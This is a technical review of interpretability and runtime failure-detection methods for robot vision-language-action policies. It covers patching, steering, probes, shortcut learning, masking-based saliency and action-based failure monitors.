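In *VLA-Trace*, Shi and colleagues blocked attention between groups of tokens instead of replacing activations. If the part of the network that generates the movement can't attend to the text, information from the instruction can reach it only through other tokens. The table shows π0.5's success rates as percentages of 200 attempts per suite.

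| Blocked attention | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| From movement to text | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| From movement to images | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Between images and text | 0.0 | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| Between images and text, and from movement to text | 71.5 | 10.5 | 70.5 | 46.0 |

π0.5 can't solve the tasks in the Goal column without the instruction. It does very well on them when the movement has no direct access to the text, but fails when the images and the text can't interact. This suggests that the instruction reaches the movement through the image tokens, which absorb it inside the vision-language model. That would also explain why editing the instruction's own tokens works at layers 2 and 5 but not at layers 9 and 13. The researchers interpret the results differently, concluding that π0.5 depends mainly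 on a route from vision to action, which limits the role of language.

The LIBERO-10 column is harder to explain. Blocking all the text tokens lowers success by 54.5 points there and by an average of 13.8 points over the four suites, but blocking only the instruction's tokens lowers it by an average of 1.3 points. The remaining text tokens are a start marker and a newline, so most of the drop on LIBERO-10 probably has little to do with the instruction. Even more surprisingly, blocking two routes at once leaves 71.5% success, more than blocking either one alone. Text tokens that the network has processed without the images may interfere with the action expert, so that it performs better without them.

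In OpenVLA, by contrast, blocking the model's access to the text while it generates the action reduces success to 0% on every suite, whereas blocking access to the image leaves success between 1% and 44%. However, OpenVLA's prompt comes after the image, so the text tokens can absorb information about the scene, and blocking them removes much more than the instruction.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, patched the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from LIBERO-10 demonstrations and altered the instruction in five ways: with synonyms, with more general words, with reversed directions (such as "left" for "right"), with objects that aren't in the scene, and by deleting it. The effect of a layer is

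M(corrupted run with the clean activation at this layer) − M(corrupted run),

where M is the error of the predicted movement compared with the demonstration.

Reversed directions and empty instructions had strong effects, but naming an absent object had little effect. In π0.5, the effects were concentrated in the expert's earliest layers and some later ones. In GR00T N1.7, they were concentrated in the first third of its 32 layers, near the layers where language enters. The paper explains the signs of these effects in two incompatible ways, so only their sizes are informative. M compares every movement with the original demonstration, so it can't show whether the policy correctly followed a reversed direction.

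Most of these layer profiles come from attribution patching, which approximates the effect of patching by multiplying the difference between the clean and corrupted activations by the gradient of M. This takes less compute because it doesn't need a separate run for each layer. For GR00T N1.7, the approximation correlated strongly with true patching (r = 0.946). For π0.5, the correlation was not significant (r = 0.089), so its detailed profile is unreliable, though patching selected layers directly also showed strong effects in early layers.

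All three studies find that π0.5 encodes the instruction but that the object it names has limited influence on the movement. Shi and colleagues also found that changing the object's name in the instruction often failed to redirect the robot. For example, replacing "moka pot" with "frypan" lowered success from 75% to 30%, so the policy still did the original task in many attempts. The studies also agree that language has much of its effect early, but they measured this in different parts of the network. π0.5 most likely loses the details of an instruction where the image tokens absorb it. To test this, one could change only the object's name, patch the image tokens layer by layer, and check which object the arm reaches for.

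### Replaying one task during another

Grant and colleagues also recorded π0.5's activations during one task and injected them while the robot was in a different scene with a different instruction. At every step, they replaced the output of the action expert's last two layers at all 50 action positions. The policy completed the task it was given in 2.6% of 1,968 attempts, and in 99.6% its movements were closer to those of the recorded task. They conclude that the activations represent fixed coordinates in the workspace rather than an abstract task such as "pick up the cup".

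But after the last layer, the network only converts each activation into a movement. Replacing that layer's whole output removes almost all of the current scene's influence on the action, so the robot will repeat the recorded movement regardless of how the earlier layers represent the task. The paper's appendix confirms that the policy's output exactly matches the recorded action if the random noise that starts the generation is also the same.

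For other policies, the result depends on whether the count includes unclear cases. X-VLA followed the recorded task in 99.8% of the steps that showed a clear difference, but in only 39.5% of all steps.

On a real arm, injection made π0.5 stack blocks in 26 of 26 attempts when the instruction was to put a toy in a bowl. It made the policy put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 attempts when the instruction was to stack blocks. The researchers then moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 cm. Without injection, the policy reached for the object's new position, so it does respond to where the object is in ordinary use. With injection, the arm went to the old position in all 50 attempts, so the coordinates it followed came from the recording.

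SmolVLA's result is more useful for diagnosis because its vision-language model and action expert are easier to tell apart. Injection into the expert redirected 78.6% of attempts and typically sent the arm to the wrong place, while injection into the vision-language model redirected 25.6% and typically made the arm stall. Grant and colleagues therefore suggest that a confident reach to the wrong place points to a fault in the action expert, and a lack of committed movement points to one in the vision-language model. This rule comes from faults the researchers introduced, and natural failures may not follow it. For example, if the vision-language model encodes the wrong position for a bowl, the arm should also reach confidently for the wrong place.

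### Reaching for the wrong place with the right position available

In *ProbeAct*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of fault in natural failures. They trained a probe to predict the positions of a task's objects from layer 8 of OpenVLA-OFT. Its R² on held-out data was 0.968, and a probe on layer 28 of 32 still reached 0.934. They then ran 300 attempts in scenes with altered object layouts and compared the probe's error with the hand's distance from the target when the gripper first closed.

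| Attempts | Average error of the probed position | Average distance of the hand from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 3.4 cm | 7.8 cm |
| Failed | 10.4 cm | 34.9 cm |

In failed attempts, the hand closed about 35 cm from the target, although a probe could estimate the target's position from the activations with an error of only 10.4 cm (the paper's table gives this figure, but its text says 12.4). This places most of the fault after perception, in the layers that turn the position into a movement. Zhang and colleagues place all of it there, which the table doesn't support. The probe's error is three times as large in failed attempts as in successful ones, and a gripper that aimed 10 cm to the side of a bowl would usually miss.

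Their recovery system uses the probed positions while the robot runs. It registers a failed grasp if the gripper closes completely, or if the hand rises while the probed object stays where it was. After one failure it pushes the arm back and lets the policy try again. After a second failure near the same point c, it keeps the hand out of a sphere of radius r around c. It does this by making the smallest change to each movement u that satisfies

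2(x − c)·u ≥ −γ(‖x − c‖² − r²),

where x is the hand's position and γ sets how quickly the hand may approach the boundary. When the hand is on the boundary, the right-hand side is zero, so any movement into the sphere is ruled out.

Success on LIBERO-Plus rose from 69.6% to 74.1%. The largest gain, from 31.9% to 40.3%, came when the robot started in an unusual pose. On the Goal suite, the system completed 151 tasks that the unmodified policy had failed. Both versions succeeded on another 1,643 and both failed on 724, which leaves 73 of the 2,591 tasks unaccounted for. If only the unmodified policy completed those 73, the net gain is 78 tasks, about half of the 151.

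The improvement shows that the position is useful for recovery, but not whether the policy ignores it. The system steers the hand away from places where it has failed, not towards the probed position, and Zhang and colleagues don't measure how much of the gain depends on the probe. A direct test would shift the encoded position by a few centimetres and check whether the hand follows. If the hand doesn't follow, even when the shift covers every token and layer that encodes the position, the policy is ignoring the position.

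### Steering along a direction

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered policies through individual neurons. In a feed-forward layer, each neuron i has a fixed vector w_i, and the layer's output is the sum

Σ f_i(x) w_i,

where f_i(x) is the neuron's activity for input x. Comparing w_i with the model's vocabulary shows which words it makes more likely. The researchers chose neurons whose top words relate to an idea such as "slow" and clamped them while the policy ran.

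In simulation, steering with the "fast" neurons moved OpenVLA's hand 27.7% further on average than steering with the "slow" ones. On a real arm running π0-FAST, the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths and the "slow" neurons the smallest movements, but the "high" and "fast" neurons had hardly any effect. Steering with random neurons barely changed anything. In the speed test, the robot executed only the unmodified policy's actions while the researchers recorded what the steered policy would have done, so the test shows that steering changed the commands but doesn't show how a steered robot would behave.

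Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, start from a quantity they want to control. They average a layer's tokens into one vector x and train a linear probe ξ = W·x + b to predict the quantity. If ξ is below a minimum ξ_min, the smallest change that corrects it is

u = (ξ_min − ξ) W / ‖W‖².

For example, with W = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (1, 0.5), the probe's output is 5. To raise it to 10, the method adds 5 × (3, 4)/25 = (0.6, 0.8) to x, and the new vector (1.6, 1.3) gives 4.8 + 5.2 = 10. If the output is already high enough, the method leaves x unchanged.

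This guarantees the probe's output but not the robot's behaviour, so they also ran π0.5 with the correction. The table shows how often the robot did what they wanted, in 100 simulated attempts for the wine bottle and 50 real ones for each of the other tasks.

| Wanted behaviour | Unmodified | Reworded prompt | Neurons, as in Häon and colleagues | Probe-based correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
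| Grasp a full mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Pick a banana, not a fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The policy must therefore use information in these directions to choose a grasp or an object. The probes' accuracy alone wouldn't show this. In MIND's clamping tests on π0.5, a feature that predicted a movement well pushed the arm the opposite way. Buurmeijer and colleagues also found the robot's position much easier to read from the activations than its next movement, which is unsurprising because most of the policies they tested receive the position as an input.

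Their correction adds the same vector to every token, which may seem to conflict with another result from *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. When Grant and colleagues passed π0.5's action-expert activations through a sparse autoencoder token by token, the policy's success rate averaged 81%. When they used the average over the tokens and wrote the result back to every position, the success rate fell to 3%. The same change reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 80% to 7%.

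In π0.5, each of these tokens stands for a different action in the chunk. Overwriting them all with one vector removes the differences between approaching an object, grasping it and moving away, while adding the same vector to each preserves those differences. SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5 tolerated averaging, and X-VLA did better with it. In small tests on OpenVLA-OFT with averaging, adding the autoencoder's edit to the original activations instead of replacing them raised success from 0% to 73%. Averaging destroys control in some policies if the average replaces the original activations, but this doesn't rule out using averages to read or steer a policy.

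### Activations that never occur naturally

A common objection to all these experiments is that a large intervention puts the network in a state it never reaches on its own, so its behaviour there may be poor evidence about ordinary failures. The activations injected from other tasks are clearly unusual. In one layer, they lay 46.9 units from the centre of the natural activations, on a measure that accounts for normal variation, compared with 18.0 for natural activations from the same held-out tasks.

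Grant and colleagues answered part of this objection with a control. They replaced the activations with random vectors of the same length, which are at least as far from natural ones. In 200 attempts, the movements resembled the recorded task 45.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Unusual activations alone therefore don't make the robot perform another task. But the random vectors also cut success from 95% to 30% on Goal and from 92% to 0% on Object, so we can conclude very little from the fact alone that injection makes a policy fail at its own task.

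Random vectors are also an imperfect control for injected activations. They have the right length but no meaningful content, whereas an injected activation is realistic but in the wrong scene. The mismatch between activation and scene might trigger behaviour that neither random vectors nor ordinary operation would produce. A closer control uses real activations from a third task, as in the patching experiment with filler, where another task's edit gave only 2 successes in 150 attempts. Another control injects activations from the same task to check whether the replacement itself does damage. In π0.5, this left the success rate within 5 points of normal on three suites but lowered it from 86.0% to 75.2% on LIBERO-10.

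Weaker interventions stay closer to natural activations, but they can impair the policy at strengths too low to be informative. With 25% of the recorded activations mixed into the current ones, π0.5 followed the recorded task in only 4 of 35 attempts, yet success at its own task fell from 34 to 19. At 50%, it followed the recorded task in 34 of 35.

Removing information can also make a policy fail because the resulting activations are unlike those it normally produces. Grant and colleagues report that π0.5 fails when they remove the directions from which a probe predicts its movements. To show that the policy needs these particular directions, they would also have to test the effect of removing random directions that account for an equal share of the activation. Patching a failed attempt with activations from a successful one in nearly the same scene should keep the activations closer to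 normal, and it directly tests whether changing them can prevent the failure.

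## Brittle visual features and how masking exposes them

A brittle feature is one that predicts the right action in the training data but isn't what makes that action right, such as the usual position of a bowl that never moved in the demonstrations. (Some of the memorised features that sparse autoencoders find may be brittle in this sense.)

### Causal confusion and the copycat problem

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that more input can make a cloned policy worse. Its example is a driving policy whose camera also shows a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the demonstrations, "brake if the light is on" predicts the driver's action almost perfectly. But the light is an effect of braking, so when the policy drives by itself, the light stays off and the car doesn't start to brake. The paper calls this failure causal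 confusion. If the dashboard is hidden, the same network has to rely on the pedestrian ahead to decide when to brake.

Held-out demonstrations can't reveal the fault, because in them the light still comes on when the driver brakes. In the game Pong, adding the previous action to the image lowered both the error on held-out demonstrations and the score in play. De Haan and colleagues cite a similar result from simulated driving. A policy that received the car's past path predicted the demonstrations better than one without it, but covered about half the distance and had about twice as many collisions.

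Their remedy is an early use of masking. They train one network while randomly masking its inputs, then run it on different subsets of those inputs and keep the subset with which it earns the most reward or agrees best with an expert.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) traces the copycat problem, a common form of causal confusion, to the policy's reliance on the previous action. A driver at a red light brakes for many steps and then accelerates. A policy that repeats the previous action is right at every step except the one where the light turns green, but on the road it would never set off. The researchers propose that the problem arises only when the demonstrator's actions change slowly and the policy can work out the previous action from its input, for example by comparing two consecutive frames.

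One way to test whether a policy is copying its earlier actions is to train a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. On all six simulated robots tested, the cloned policy's actions were easier to predict than the demonstrator's. For a one-legged hopper, the squared error was 0.0011 for the policy and 0.0086 for the demonstrator. A two-legged walker fell because its right knee kept repeating the same movement.

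They then trained the policy against an adversary, a second network that predicts the previous action from the policy's activations. The adversary also receives the correct next action, so discarding information that the two actions share does not help the policy. Combined with an information bottleneck, this raised the walker's reward from 592 to 1,296, about half of the demonstrator's 2,428. It did not significantly improve results in experiments with images.

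Newer policies can have the opposite fault and depend too little on past actions. Torne, Tang and colleagues ran a similar test on diffusion policies, which refine random noise into actions, in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025). The policies' actions depended much less on the previous action than the demonstrators' did, while older policies that predict a single best action still copied the previous one. Training the diffusion policies to predict past actions as well as future ones helped, although *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) found that this doesn't always fix policies that receive long histories. OpenVLA receives no history, so any brittle features it uses must be in the current image or the instruction.

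### Tracing a shortcut to the training data

Relying on brittle features is also called shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot episodes whose parts come from different laboratories. Each part has little variety and looks unlike the others. When told to put a spoon on a towel, three policies trained on the collection all consistently picked up a Coke can instead, a task from a different part of the collection.

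To test the cause, the researchers built small datasets in LIBERO. In each, one half paired a set of bowl positions with one range of camera viewpoints, and the other half paired different positions with a different range. They then tested the policies on swapped pairs, with each set of positions seen from the other half's viewpoints. Policies followed the viewpoint less when each half covered a wider range of viewpoints and when the two ranges were closer together. But when each task got its own viewpoint, raising the total from two to ten, the success of MiniVLA, a small relative of OpenVLA, fell to zero on the swapped pairs.

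They repeated the experiment on a real arm with π0, two camera viewpoints and two objects. The fine-tuned policy succeeded in 20% of crossed attempts. After they added demonstrations of a third object from both viewpoints, it succeeded in 75% and no longer followed the viewpoint, even though the new data didn't contain the tested combinations. Generating artificial images of each scene from the other viewpoint instead raised success to 55%. A control with the same amount of extra data but no shared object would show how much of the improvement came from linking the viewpoints.

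*APT* gives a reason why training permits the shortcut. With image v, instruction ℓ and action a, *APT* (2026) uses the inequality

I(a; ℓ | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

The instruction can improve the action prediction by at most the uncertainty about the instruction that remains given the image. In these small datasets, the viewpoint identifies the task. When each viewpoint has only one task, no uncertainty remains, so a policy can ignore the instruction without increasing its training loss.

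The data only partly explain shortcut use. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several VLAs on the same two LIBERO tasks, each task shown from its own viewpoint, and found very different rates of shortcut use. They also tried task scrubbing, which trains the visual part of the policy to keep an adversary from identifying the task from the image tokens. The table gives the results on crossed pairs without and with scrubbing, averaged over three training runs.

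| Policy | Attempts that follow the viewpoint | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 99% → 0% | 0% → 48% |
| π0.5 | 100% → 28% | 0% → 28% |
| MiniVLA | 100% → 0% | 0% → 26% |
| SmolVLA with an older vision-language model | 45% → 0% | 4% → 64% |
| SmolVLA | 0% → 0% | 10% → 73% |

SmolVLA never followed the viewpoint but still failed 90% of the time without scrubbing, so avoiding a shortcut isn't enough for success. The gains from scrubbing may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the scrubbing strength for each policy partly based on success on crossed pairs.

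They could also estimate shortcut use from activations, without running the robot. Let h be the average activation of the action tokens in the last layer for a crossed pair. Let c_task be the average for training examples with the same instruction, and c_cue the average for those with the same viewpoint. The action margin is

m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖,

which is −1 if h coincides with c_task and +1 if it coincides with c_cue. Over 21 combinations of policy and viewpoint gap, the margin ranked the policies in nearly the same order as their actual shortcut rates (Kendall's τ = 0.83). However, a researcher has to suspect a particular cue before computing it.

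Blocking attention one layer at a time showed that the image moves the activations towards the task associated with the viewpoint in early layers of all three policies examined. In SmolVLA, later layers use the instruction to move the activations back, but in shortcut-prone policies this correction is weak or reversed. After scrubbing, linear probes could still identify the task from the image tokens, even in policies that no longer followed the viewpoint.

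### Scoring the regions of an image

Masking can look for brittle features without a suspect. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, blur random parts of the camera images and measure how much the policy's action changes. They first compute the action a* for the original image V. They then divide the image into a 7 × 7 grid, keep each cell sharp with probability p, blur the rest, and compute the action again. After N such masks, the Interventional Significance Score (ISS) of region i is

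ISS_i = 1/(N(1 − p)) · Σ_k (1 − m_i,k) ‖π(V_k) − a*‖²,

where V_k is the image under mask k, and m_i,k is 1 if region i is sharp and 0 if it is blurred. The score is roughly the average squared change in the action over the runs in which region i was blurred. The researchers used 100 masks and p = 0.3, which took about five seconds per moment, 66 times as long as running the policy once.

The Nuisance Mass Ratio (NMR) then measures how much of this influence comes from irrelevant regions. The simulator labels each pixel as the arm, an object or surface the task needs, or nuisance, such as a wall. The ratio at 10% is the fraction of the top-scoring 10% of pixels that are labeled nuisance. Despite its name, it counts pixels rather than summing their scores.

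For example, suppose an image has four equal regions, each blurred half the time, and the squared changes add up when several regions are blurred. Each region's expected score is then its own effect plus half the sum of the other three regions' effects.

| Region | Effect when blurred alone | ISS |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 2 | 5.5 |
| Bowl | 4 | 6.5 |
| Window (nuisance) | 3 | 6.0 |
| Wall (nuisance) | 0 | 4.5 |

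The top 50% contains the bowl and the window, so the ratio is 0.5. The top 25% contains only the bowl, so the ratio is 0. The result therefore depends heavily on the cutoff.

The wall scores 4.5 although it has no effect, because other regions are often blurred at the same time. This doesn't change the ranking, but it would distort a sum of scores. The two nuisance regions have 47% of the total score (10.5 of 22.5) but only 33% of the real effects (3 of 9). Subtracting the average change over all masks, 4.5, from every score gives 1, 2, 1.5 and 0, which brings the nuisance regions' share back to 33%.

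### When the estimate is unbiased

Zhang and colleagues prove that the ISS is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over the random choice of masks. The proof assumes that masks are drawn at random with a known p and that the policy always gives the same action for the same masked image. π0.5 starts from random noise, so if the noise differs between runs, every score also includes the change caused by the noise alone.

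The ISS is an unbiased estimate of the average change while region i is blurred. That average includes the effects of other blurred regions, so the ISS is a biased estimate of region i's own effect, as the wall in the example shows.

An unbiased score can still be noisy. With 100 masks and p = 0.3, a region is blurred about 70 times, give or take five, but the formula always divides by 70. A region blurred 75 times therefore scores about 7% too high. Dividing by the actual count would remove this error and keep the score unbiased, as long as the count isn't zero.

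The squared change in the action is a substitute for the KL divergence between the policy's action distributions with and without the mask. The two are proportional if both distributions are normal with the same fixed variance σ², since the divergence is then ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²/2σ², where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average actions. The substitute fails when a task has several good solutions. If the arm can pass an obstacle on either side, blurring an unimportant patch might switch it from left to right and produce a large score without making the movement any worse. The researchers acknowledge this limit.

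### How well the ratio predicted success

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 3,600 demonstrations of 18 simulated tasks, such as closing a jar and opening a drawer. They tested it on those tasks and 23 new ones, with 25 attempts per task for each of five random seeds. Its success rate averaged 59.1% on the training tasks, 28.7% on the 13 new tasks with similar objects or movements, and 17.0% on the other ten, which were unrelated.

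Across all 41 tasks, the NMR at the 10% cutoff had a correlation of −0.77 with success, so failures tended to be more common on tasks where nuisance regions had more influence. The correlation was negative at all five cutoffs from 1% to 20% and strongest at 10%.

The correlation corresponds to about 59% of the variance in success, but it is weaker evidence about generalisation than it seems because it combines training tasks with new ones. A new task could raise the ratio and lower success for separate reasons, so a correlation within the 23 new tasks would be more convincing. The ratio also depends on how much of the image is nuisance. If background covers 60% of the pixels, random scores would give a ratio of about 0.6, so tasks with small objects may have high ratios whatever the policy relies on. Dividing the ratio by the nuisance share of the image would correct for this.

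All the results come from one fine-tuned policy. They indicate which of its tasks are likely to fail, but not whether the ratio could identify the more robust of two policies.

### Why attention maps can mislead

An attention map takes much less computation, because the policy computes its attention weights anyway. But a weight only scales a token's value vector, so it doesn't measure how much the token contributes. A background token with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.09, less than the 0.5 from a bowl token with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5. Tokens also exchange information in earlier layers, so a wall token that receives strong attention may carry information about the bowl.

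Gerigk and colleagues tested the link by penalising attention from the action tokens to the image during training. π0 still followed the viewpoint in 68% of crossed attempts and π0.5 in 79%. Their measure of how strongly language steers the activations rose above 90% in every policy, so it did not reveal the remaining shortcut either.

Lee and colleagues found that, just before a grasp, the policy attended less to the target and gripper and more to the background in failed attempts with state hallucination than in successful attempts. This difference could have caused the failures or resulted from an already unusual scene.

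Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods by altering nuisance regions in 1,000 episodes and checking whether larger changes in the action came with larger changes in the maps. The correlations were 0.78 for the ISS and 0.64 for attention when texture changed, 0.64 and 0.49 when shape changed, and 0.72 and 0.56 when the visible patches changed. The test favours the ISS because the ISS is itself computed from changes in the action. The attention maps came from the image encoder, which processes the image before the model combines it with the instruction, so these scores don't apply to attention in the action expert.

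### Masked images are unfamiliar too

A policy may change its action because a masked image looks strange, even if the hidden region didn't matter. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) documents this problem in image classifiers. Blacking out regions pushed their predictions towards unrelated classes and made one common type of explanation indistinguishable from random ones. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces an example in which a network labels a partly masked flatworm as a crossword puzzle, apparently because of the pattern of black squares. Vision transformers can avoid much of this bias by leaving out the tokens for the hidden region.

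Blurring part of an image alters it less than blacking that part out, but a partly blurred kitchen image is still unlike anything in the demonstrations. Repeating the test with another kind of mask, such as a patch from a different demonstration, would help show whether the blur itself affects the policy. If masking a region changes the policy's behavior only when the mask is a blur, the blur is probably responsible.

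Masking part of the input can also change a policy's next action without affecting whether the task succeeds, because the policy can correct a small deviation later. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) reruns the whole task from the same starting state with parts of the input removed. This identified the information that success depends on better than measuring the immediate change in action did.

Blurring can also leave a brittle feature intact. Gerigk and colleagues trained policies in another simulator with a brown background for one task and a white one for the other. When each instruction was paired with the other task's background, π0 performed the task that matched the background in every attempt. A blurred brown background is still brown, so its ISS could be low even though it determines which task the policy performs. A camera's viewpoint affects the whole image, so blurring one region doesn't remove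 it. To find shortcuts like these, a researcher has to change the colour or move the camera while keeping the instruction the same.

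## Internal diagnostics compared with action monitors and behavioural tests

Probes, sparse features and patching all require access to a policy's activations, which the company that built the policy may not provide. The policy's actions are always available because the robot has to carry them out, so a monitor that uses only actions is a useful baseline for the internal methods. If it predicts failures as well as they do, the activations have added little to the prediction. Behavioural tests only require recording whether the robot succeeds under chosen conditions, but they take many attempts.

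### ActProbe

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, predict failures from two numbers that they compute whenever the policy outputs a new action chunk. One is the temporal consistency error. If a policy plans H actions and executes s of them before replanning, it plans the next H − s actions twice, and the error is the mean squared difference between the two plans:

TCE_t = 1/((H − s)D) · Σ_i ‖a_{t+i|t−s} − a_{t+i|t}‖².

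Here a_{t+i|t} is the action for step t + i in the chunk computed at step t, D is the number of values in an action, and the sum covers the H − s overlapping steps. For example, if the old plan moves a one-dimensional arm by 2 mm and then 3 mm, and the new plan moves it by 2 mm and then −1 mm, the error is (0² + 4²)/2 = 8. OpenVLA has no overlapping plans, so the researchers use the difference between its successive actions instead.

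The other number is the action chunk magnitude, which is the Euclidean norm of the whole chunk treated as one vector. It is high when the policy outputs large commands, such as sudden corrections.

Huang and colleagues call this a pure action-space detector, but it also receives the written task instruction and the elapsed time as a share of the time limit. A language model converts the instruction into a vector, which sets the initial memory of the detector's LSTM. Training labels every step with the outcome of the whole attempt, as in SAFE.

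The table shows the AUROC in per cent, based on the highest score in the first quarter of each attempt. RoboCasa simulates household tasks.

| Policy and benchmark | Seen tasks: ActProbe | Seen tasks: SAFE (MLP) | Unseen tasks: ActProbe | Unseen tasks: SAFE (MLP) | Unseen tasks: best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 80.1 | 77.3 | 71.4 | 58.9 | 65.2 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 76.3 | 80.9 | 73.8 | 67.9 | 67.9 |
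| GR00T, RoboCasa | 77.4 | 74.2 | 76.3 | 61.5 | 73.8 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa, short tasks | 70.0 | 73.7 | 73.8 | 71.0 | 73.1 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa, long tasks | 82.7 | 74.7 | – | – | – |

On unseen tasks, ActProbe leads the MLP version of SAFE by an average of 9.0 points and the best other method in each row by an average of 3.8. On seen tasks it leads SAFE by only 1.1 points, and SAFE is ahead with OpenVLA and on the short RoboCasa tasks with π0.5. SAFE probably does worse on unseen tasks because activations also encode the scene, so a detector can learn what failure looks like at particular tasks, which doesn't help with new ones. Adding the hand's position and velocity to ActProbe's inputs with OpenVLA also hurt results more on unseen tasks, lowering the AUROC by 10 points there and by 3 on seen tasks.

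ActProbe depends heavily on the task label. In a test on five categories of GR00T tasks, it averaged 76.8 with the correct label, 67.3 without a label and 56.8 with a label from an unrelated category. SAFE averaged 65.7, so most of ActProbe's lead in this test comes from the label. The label may help the detector interpret the movements, since a large command means something different when opening a drawer than when placing a cup. It may also just indicate which kinds of task usually fail.

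Elapsed time may inflate the scores too. The paper defines the first quarter as a fraction of each attempt. If this means a quarter of the attempt's actual length, a failure that runs for 500 steps contributes 125 steps and a success that ends after 240 contributes 60. Any score that rises with time would then be higher for the failure. SAFE's running total would also be inflated, so we can't tell which detector gains more. Over whole attempts, ActProbe reached an AUROC of 99.1 on unseen OpenVLA tasks, probably in large part because failed attempts last longer.

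The detectors performed poorly on a real humanoid. Huang and colleagues trained and calibrated them in simulation, then applied them to 24 recorded attempts at two new tasks. ActProbe classified 11 attempts correctly, SAFE 5 and a simplified version of STAC 1. Since each attempt either failed or succeeded, the better of always raising an alarm and never raising one would have classified at least 12 correctly.

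A less demanding use is to save time in simulated training, where a false alarm does little harm. When ActProbe cut off attempts that seemed hopeless, reinforcement learning reached the usual final success rate in 2.9 times fewer steps. Part of this saving came from starting a new attempt immediately after each success, which doesn't require a detector.

### Why another measure of disagreement was at chance

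ActProbe and the baseline that scored no better than guessing in Mahato and Ren's study both measure disagreement between actions. ActProbe compares plans from successive moments, while the baseline measured the variance of the actions that the policy chose for slightly shifted copies of one image.

Suppose an arm is stuck against a cupboard door and pushes left, then right, then left again. At each step, the policy might output nearly the same command for every shifted copy of the image, so the variance across the copies would be low even though the difference between successive commands would be large.

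The studies also made different comparisons. Mahato and Ren tried to distinguish the last steps before a failure from earlier steps in failed attempts, while Huang and colleagues compared failed attempts with successful ones. Erratic behaviour throughout an attempt helps to identify it as a failure but not to locate its last 15 steps.

### What STAC, FIPER and VLA-FAIL observe

Comparing two single plans can cause false alarms when a task has several good solutions. If an obstacle can be passed on either side, a policy might plan to go left and then replan to go right. STAC (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, 2024) samples many action chunks at each step and compares the distributions of the parts that overlap between successive steps. If both distributions contain both routes, the distance between them stays small. STAC adds up these distances during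 the attempt and needs only successful attempts to set its threshold.

In a simulated task in which two mobile robots close a box, STAC caught 99% of the failures and raised false alarms in 6% of the successes. It caught only 44% of failures in tests where the policy usually failed in a consistent way, for example by stalling or by confidently putting an object in the wrong place. Adding a vision-language model that watched the video raised this to 93%, but also raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. The video model took 14 seconds to answer on average, which is acceptable for a stalled robot but too slow to prevent a collision.

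Agia and colleagues also tested detectors that use internal distances. When they changed the size of the box, the policy still succeeded in 41% of attempts. One detector measured how far the policy's image embeddings (activations that summarise the camera image) were from those of earlier successes, and it flagged all of the successful attempts. This distance measures how unfamiliar the scene is, and policies can often cope with unfamiliar scenes.

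*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a method that raises an alarm only when the scene is unfamiliar and the actions are also uncertain. To measure unfamiliarity, FIPER uses embeddings from successful robot attempts to train a small network to match the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights. The match is worse for unfamiliar embeddings, so the error serves as the score. To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples many action chunks and computes their entropy. If half of the samples pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the variance is high, but the entropy is still fairly low because the samples form two tight groups.

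Over five tasks, FIPER caught 91% of failures and flagged 35% of successes. A version that raised the alarm on either signal alone, with the same kind of threshold, caught every failure but flagged 95% of successes. Römer and colleagues also found that adding up scores over a whole attempt, as STAC does, worked much better on tasks where failures last much longer than successes. They conclude that this approach detects failures mainly by their length.

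*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) combines an internal signal with an action signal and raises an alarm when either is high. The internal signal measures how far the current last-layer activations are from those in the training data, using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much activations normally vary in each direction. The method computes this distance separately for each action in the chunk, always from the same starting noise, so that random noise in the action expert doesn't change the score. The action signal is the disagreement between overlapping plans, divided by the speed of the movement and smoothed over time. Together, the two signals add at most 3 milliseconds per chunk and require no failed attempts.

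The researchers report that the internal signal warns earlier and the action signal is more accurate. On simulated tasks, this holds for X-VLA, but for π0.5 the action signal was better on average in both accuracy (0.75 against 0.64 for the internal signal, where 1 is perfect) and a measure that penalises late detection (0.46 against 0.52, where lower is better). The internal signal was more useful when a policy kept repeating the same failed movement, because successive plans then agree with each other.

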